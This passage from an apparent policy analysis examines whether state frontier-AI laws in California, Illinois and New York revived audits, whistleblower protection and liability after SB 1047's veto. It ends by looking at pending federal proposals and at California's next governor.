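| Whistleblower protection for contractors | No, though New York's general law covers many | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| Duty of reasonable care | No | Senate draft, as reported |
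| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No; New York passed one, then removed it | Several would let the government stop a model |

The claim that audits returned within a year is correct. California legislators removed the audit clause from SB 53 in early September 2025. Illinois legislators announced SB 315, which included audits, on 13 May 2026, and Pritzker signed it in July, ten months after the California amendment. SB 315 also extended whistleblower protection. It has a section for frontier developers' staff and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who report breaches of the new law in good faith.

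Critics can reply that it was a different state that revived the audit requirement. No legislature has yet passed a disclosure law and later added a compulsory audit, which is the sequence supporters of the gradual approach had in mind. Illinois passed its framework duty and its audit duty together, so it is at least as good an example of what a package can achieve as of what a gradual approach can.

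Supporters reasonably answer that the state where a duty originates matters less when the same companies operate everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as essentially a national framework. On this view, the parts are accumulating across states as each legislature copies the last one and adds something. The argument depends on Illinois keeping its law, and the original FRONTIER Act would have displaced Illinois's audit duty.

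The claim that liability did not return also holds up. None of the three laws includes SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. According to LegiScan's summary, SB 315 creates no private right of action, so a person harmed by a breach can't sue under it, and Latham & Watkins notes that only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. California's main debate about liability in 2026, over SB 813, was about whether certified developers should have more protection from lawsuits.

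Critics attribute this to passing the popular parts first, because nobody then has to accept liability to get them. Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, came to think that replacing SB 1047 with a narrower bill was a mistake.

Supporters can reply that liability had already failed as part of a package, which Newsom vetoed. The state laws also left older legal claims in place, and California's Attorney General used some of them to sue OpenAI in November 2026. To show that SB 53 displaced liability, critics would need evidence that a duty of care lost a vote it could have won if paired with transparency rules. No such vote took place in the three states after their frontier laws passed. That could be because the laws displaced liability, but it could also be because the governors would have refused liability in any form.

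The federal proposals make displacement look less likely than it did at the end of 2025. After the Hugging Face break-in showed what SB 53 missed, a duty of care and powers to stop a model reappeared in serious drafts, some with Republican support. The existing disclosure laws didn't prevent that and may even have helped, because the gap between California's requirements and OpenAI's experience was easy to describe. But these are still only proposals, and an incident brought the subject back, not the reports that SB 53 requires.

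California will soon provide a better test. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any bill based on the state's November recommendations for safety standards and emergency powers will go to his successor. Legislators can no longer offer transparency reports or basic whistleblower protection in exchange, since both are already law. They could still offer audits, which the state's new rules for auditors will make easier to require, or drop them again to save the rest of the bill.
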